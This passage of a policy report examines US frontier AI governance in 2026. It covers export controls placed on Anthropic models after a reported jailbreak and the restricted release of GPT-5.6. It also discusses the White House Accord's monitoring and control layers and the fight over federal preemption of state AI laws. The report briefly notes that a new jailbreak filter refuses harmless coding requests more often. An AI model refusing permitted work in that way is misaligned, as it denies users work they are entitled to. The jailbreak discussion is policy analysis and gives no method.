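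On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. According to DW's summary of a Reuters report, Lutnick's letter tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised earlier government access to major models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for federal testing.

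The intervention produced a fix and firmer cooperation in under three weeks, faster than any lawsuit would have. But it also cut off customers everywhere from two models that the government later agreed were fit to sell.

Export law is also a poor tool for the purpose because its restrictions depend on who is foreign. A company that could verify nationality would have had to cut off a hospital in Canada but could have kept serving a criminal in Ohio. Export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, so a letter like this could not recall an open-weight model.

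### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI was preparing its own release at the time. It had shown the White House what GPT-5.6 could do, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners.

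It is unclear how much the government controlled that list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, that the launch was limited to about 20 partners, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman's complaint on X, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, suggests that Axios' account is closer. He did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

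OpenAI's own rules would have allowed it to release the model to everyone. The company had found that Sol, the largest version, could discover bugs in web browsers and build parts of an attack but did not complete a working attack by itself, which put it below OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. The government had no published threshold, and the classified benchmarks that Trump had ordered on June 2 were not due until August.

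| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Letter requiring an export license | Request to the company |
| Legal authority | Export Control Reform Act and a rule on military intelligence users | None cited |
| Reason given | National security; a reported jailbreak, explained verbally | No published criterion |
| Effect | Both models off for all users | Release to a small group of partners |
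| Ways to contest it | Negotiation; a customer's lawsuit | Refusal, at some risk |
| Outcome | Controls lifted after 18 days | OpenAI promised wider release within weeks |

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's case. They were legally voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to them two weeks after Lutnick had shown what he could do to a company's newest product. Asked in July whether the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June order's process.

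ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", and Anthropic's letter literally fits that description. According to Constantin, executives at frontier companies told Politico that the improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Biden's order did not assign anyone to choose developers' customers.

Members of both parties raised similar concerns at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

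His position has some merit, because a fixed rule written in May might not have covered a jailbreak found in June, and officials need to move quickly when a model is already in use. But a statute can also allow fast action, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency order would, with time limits and eventual court review.

Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack needs and how easily others could find the technique. Officials could use such a scale to say in advance when they would step in. But the companies are writing a scale that would score their own models, so a government that adopted it unchanged would base its decisions to intervene on criteria set by the firms it might need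 to stop.

### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was a voluntary agreement. On September 29 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, with OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company would set up four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
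2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and oversees the repairs.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* and ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

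The accord calls for outside audits, which neither California's nor New York's law requires. Its ban on unintended hacking responds to that summer's attacks. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and a company that never hired an auditor would owe no fine. Illinois's audit rules are stricter about independence and publication.

The accord's membership is also incomplete. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either. Brookings counts Microsoft among the developers that SB 53 covers, so a state law applies to a company that did not sign the national accord.

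The accord has had little follow-up. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows its measures to become law or regulation over time. Trump said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety but named no members and didn't explain how it would work. On the day of the signing, he ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, which would have been November 28. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has no stated role in checking whether the six companies keep their commitments.

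Existing law could give the accord some force. If a company advertised that it followed the accord while ignoring its auditor, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat the claim as deceptive. But they would first have to learn what the auditor found, and under the accord those findings go to the company's board.

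## Should a federal law override state law?

No measure the administration has taken, including Executive Order 14365 and the White House Accord, has displaced a state frontier AI law. For now, almost certainly only Congress has the legal power to override the states and set a single national rule. It would have to choose which state rules to displace, and people who agree that it has this power disagree sharply about that choice.

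### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Courts recognize three forms of preemption:

- Express preemption, in which Congress writes the bar into a statute. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, for instance, forbids states to tax internet access.
- Conflict preemption, in which nobody can obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. If a federal law told developers to keep a security audit secret and a state told them to publish it, the state law would give way.
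- Field preemption, in which Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room. Nuclear safety is the usual example, though in 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic.

All three forms of preemption require a federal law, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety. Opponents of state AI laws therefore have to read an older statute broadly or rely on the Constitution.

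The constitutional argument against state AI laws rests on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from it that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. A developer releases one model to the whole country, so a rule written in California or New York can in practice govern the model that customers in Texas use.

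In 2023 the Supreme Court made it harder to argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate trade. It rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to void a law merely because of its effects elsewhere. State frontier AI laws look even safer, because they treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike and cost little relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. A state rule that stopped a model's release would be more vulnerable, since the burden would be much heavier. Congress can also permit states to burden interstate trade if it does so clearly.

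### What the president and his agencies can do alone

An executive order can override state law only when the president uses a power that the Constitution or Congress gives him. In a 2020 case about identity theft in Kansas, the Supreme Court explained that federal laws take priority over state law but the enforcement preferences of federal officials do not.

In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, EPIC director Alan Butler (2025) applies the same reasoning to Trump's order and argues that each agency has its own limits. The Federal Communications Commission regulates particular kinds of communications providers, and AI companies aren't among them. Butler also doubts that the Commerce Department can withhold broadband money from states with AI laws. Senator Cruz's 2025 proposal would have attached that condition by statute, which suggests that the department lacked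 the power to do it alone.

Butler also argued that the Justice Department had no standing to challenge state AI laws by itself and would most likely join companies' lawsuits. Four months later, the department joined xAI's suit in Colorado. Butler's claim about standing is probably too strong, because the department has sued states directly before. It sued Arizona over a 2010 immigration law, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down most of the disputed provisions. But in that case the department could rely on detailed federal immigration statutes, and it has nothing comparable for AI.

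### The FTC's theory

The FTC has tried to base preemption on an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. In its proposed policy statement of July 1, the agency reasons that consumers expect an AI model to aim for accuracy, so a company that secretly steers the model's answers toward an ideological goal deceives them. The proposal excludes "hallucinations", the confident mistakes that models make because of technical limits.

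The commission applies this reasoning to state law. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the proposal claims that Colorado's 2024 act may push companies to make outputs less accurate to avoid liability for unequal effects on different groups. The FTC (2026) describes such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". It also says that a state law requiring deception "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

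The proposal also offers companies a way to obey both laws, which weakens the claim of conflict. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that a company could prominently disclose that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy. If that disclosure is enough, the commission would have to argue instead that state law obstructs the purpose of the federal law.

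EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argue that a company does not mislead consumers by complying with a state civil rights rule, because reasonable people expect companies to follow the law, including laws against discrimination. EPIC adds that a biased system may itself violate Section 5. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition, which the FTC said especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. A company that stopped testing for bias in order to satisfy the FTC could therefore violate the same statute.

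EPIC also objects that an agency can't preempt state law with a policy statement. Agencies can displace state law through binding regulations if Congress has given them authority over the subject, but a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets its powers. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its approval of a drug label blocked lawsuits in state courts, partly because the agency had not let the states comment first. The FTC did ask for comments, so its position is slightly better, but a court would still decide for itself what Section 5 displaces. Public Citizen's *Brief comment period for FTC’s AI policy statement ends soon* notes that every state has a law modeled on Section 5. Those laws make it hard to argue that the federal act leaves states little room.

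Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, report that some supporters of preemption worry about free speech and whether the FTC's proposal would work in practice. The proposal's main example was already out of date, because Colorado had replaced its 2024 act in May (Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

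A complete victory for the FTC would barely affect frontier safety law, because California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and none requires a model to alter a truthful answer. By the end of November, no court had ruled on the FTC's theory or on the Commerce Clause argument against a state AI law. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, said in May that preemption authority "ultimately lies" with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

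### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle the question expressly, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for frontier safety. The bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July forbids states to adopt or enforce laws in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Section 9(b) bars any state requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers with respect to any Covered Subject Area". Four savings clauses leave states free to pass and enforce:

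- general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", such as ordinary negligence law;
- rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy rules, as long as they impose no substantive duties on how developers train, evaluate or release models;
- laws that protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI, including age checks and parental controls;
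- rules for a state's own purchase and use of AI.

The preemption in Section 9 is much narrower than what the White House requested in March. Trump's framework asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Under Section 9, the attorneys general suing OpenAI over its marketing could continue their lawsuits.

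The word "new" could lead to a dispute over whether the clause covers existing state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at the three existing frontier laws, and the words "adopt or enforce" support that reading. But Illinois could argue that duties already enacted when Congress acts aren't new. Naming the laws in the bill would avoid a lawsuit.

The incident-reporting clause may be too broad. The areas on disclosure and audits concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models, but the reporting area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The section also defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, whatever its size. If a state required the maker of a small medical model to report cases in which the model misread scans, the company could argue that Section 9 blocks that duty, even though the federal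 bill would impose none on it. A judge might reject the argument because the clause's heading refers to "frontier AI". Brad Carson, the president of ARI, had this kind of drafting problem in mind when he warned that courts might apply the section to laws on harm to patients and consumers.

Representative Lori Trahan's November 19 outline would make the federal law a minimum standard rather than a maximum. It would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reports that she hasn't released the full text, so the proposal's effect on any particular state law is partly a guess.

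### Four state rules under both versions

| State rule | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audit | Falls | Stands if it is more protective than the federal audit |
| Connecticut's rule on companion chatbots and minors | Stands | Should stand |
| Hypothetical: state approval before a model's release | Falls | Probably stands, unless a court finds a conflict |
| Hypothetical: state order halting a dangerous model | Unclear | Probably stands, unless a court finds a conflict |

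Illinois's audit clearly falls within the July bill's second area. Under the November outline, its survival depends on how a judge compares state and federal law. The Illinois auditor checks a developer's compliance with the state's transparency duties as well as with its own framework, while the federal auditor would check only the framework. But the federal bill also requires licensed organizations to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate, which Illinois does not. A judge would probably keep Illinois's audit if comparing only the two audits, but might displace it if comparing the two laws as a whole. The practical stakes are modest, because Illinois can accept a federal rule that requires substantially equivalent audits.

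Connecticut's rule on companion chatbots is outside all three areas, and the clause on minors protects it anyway. The White House framework would protect it less. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would spare "generally applicable" child-protection laws, but Connecticut's rule is specific to chatbots.

State requirements to report incidents involving adults would be harder to protect from federal override. If Connecticut required developers to report every case in which a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, the clause on minors would preserve the rule for cases involving children, but a developer could argue that the federal bar on incident reporting applies to cases involving adults.

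The July bill would bar a state from requiring developers to get its approval before releasing a model, because the bill's audit area includes any "approval as a condition of" release. It might not bar a state from letting its attorney general halt a model after learning that it was dangerous, because that order would not be a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, but that limit doesn't bind states. The July bill would therefore stop Illinois from requiring an audit but might leave it free to halt a model, which the bill's sponsors probably did not intend.

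A developer would still argue that the state's order conflicts with the federal process, which has notice, hearings and time limits. Making the federal law a minimum standard wouldn't end that argument unless Congress ruled it out. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit over a car without an airbag, even though the federal safety statute contained a savings clause. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the suit would have removed that choice. A developer could similarly argue that Congress chose to allow releases unless the Commerce Secretary objects.

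### Who decides what is "more protective"

If Congress set minimum federal standards that states could exceed, but didn't say who decides whether a state law is allowed, courts would decide after a developer sued or refused to comply. Judges in different parts of the country could disagree for years. Congress could instead give the job to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be faster but would answer to the president, so decisions could change between administrations. In 2019 the Trump administration withdrew California's permission to set stricter standards for greenhouse gases from cars, and in 2022 the Biden administration restored it.

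Federal health privacy law offers a better model. It also sets a floor, and its regulations define a "more stringent" state law, mainly as one that restricts disclosure further or gives patients greater rights. Congress could define "more protective" for each frontier duty, for example as setting a shorter deadline or covering more kinds of incident. California's 15-day deadline would then give way to the federal 72 hours. Other comparisons would still be difficult. A state that made developers publish unredacted audit reports would give the public more information but also show thieves where a company's security was weak.

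### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of overriding state law want developers to follow one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the bill as creating a "uniform national standard" for disclosure, audits and reporting. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the earlier House draft, warned about falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

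Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, made a more careful case on a panel on December 1. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wants a harmonized national approach. As an example of conflicting rules, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. The three state frontier laws contain no such conflict, because a company can satisfy all of them by following the strictest.

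The better argument for a ceiling is that a single state could end up deciding for the whole country. This would happen if the state required its own approval before release and companies preferred to release a model everywhere at once. People in the other 49 states couldn't vote its legislators out, and its officials would lack the classified information that federal testers can use. A floor would not prevent this, nor would it create the harmonized approach Schruers wants.

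Utah's Doug Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, partly agrees. On the same panel he said that states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division resembles the one in Section 9, though the core of his own failed bill concerned catastrophic risk. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. The July version of Section 9 would bar its public safety plan and incident reports but leave its child protection plan in place.

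### The case for the states

EPIC and Fiefia both describe states with the old phrase "laboratories of democracy". A state can try a rule on a small scale, other states can copy or improve it, and Congress can adopt what works. Frontier safety law has developed roughly this way, from California through New York and Illinois to the FRONTIER Act.

The state experiments have produced few results so far. California's first official incident summaries aren't due until January 2027, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. States have shown which rules can pass and which ones companies will tolerate, but not yet which ones make models safer. This is also an argument against stopping now, because a federal ceiling enacted in early 2027 would end the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

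EPIC also disputes that states are rushing to regulate AI. Legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400 in the first half of 2026, but over 80 percent failed, and most dealt with limited uses of AI. The group adds that California is among the states with the most AI laws and is still home to most American AI companies. This is weak evidence that the laws are harmless, since the companies settled there before the laws existed.

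States also offer protection when the federal government doesn't act. Their frontier laws are the only ones in the United States written to limit catastrophic risk, and neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. A federal ceiling would make the public depend on one enforcer, and an administration that disliked the law could enforce it weakly. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting state attorneys general bring cases under the federal rules.

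### The three-year freeze

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, went much further than Section 9. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while preserving general laws and state rules on deployment and use. Its supporters included two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The draft would have displaced California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, which the July bill would probably leave in place.

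Accounts of the draft differed on how it would affect state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the draft would not override such laws.

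That uncertainty helps explain the letter that Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed on June 16. They warned that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures", according to Broadband Breakfast. Their fear was reasonable because a law that stops chatbots from encouraging self-harm looks like a rule about use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and its lawyers could then call the law a regulation of development. A state might spend much of the three years in court before winning such a case.

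Supporters of a freeze can say that it gives Congress time to write a national law before state laws multiply. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued on a panel in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. An expiry date also forces Congress to return to the subject. Fiefia replied in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

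The July bill dropped the freeze, but its narrower preemption has no end date, which ARI objects to. The freeze would have blocked many state laws during years when the technology could change a great deal. Section 9 would block fewer laws, but it would keep doing so until Congress changed it, even if the federal rules had become badly outdated.

### What supporters of state law would accept in return

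Some supporters of state law reject any deal that would override it. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, opposed the June draft because it would "tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk. Others would accept a federal override if it came with strong enough protections. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as Roll Call reports. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, then let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law.

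Reactions to the two House texts suggest that the breadth of their preemption of state law matters at least as much as the strength of their federal duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, criticized the draft and then backed the FRONTIER Act once its sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

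By Steinhauser's test, the July bill does fairly well on the duties it imposes. It requires reports of stolen weights even when nobody is hurt, which no state does, and it requires audits in every state, not just Illinois. It fails on coverage and timing. New York would require a safety framework from a company with a frontier model, $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years. The current federal text would not, and Section 9 would stop New York from requiring one.

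Timing is a larger problem. ARI points out that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for independent verification would take years to develop. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement, but the federal one wouldn't apply until March 1, 2028. Congress could fix this with little added burden on the companies by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts and letting states regulate developers that the federal duty doesn't cover.

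Those repairs would make a federal ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports a fair exchange. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A ceiling that also stopped states from setting safety standards or blocking releases would benefit the companies far more. Supporters of state law could reasonably demand an enforceable federal safety standard in return, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.
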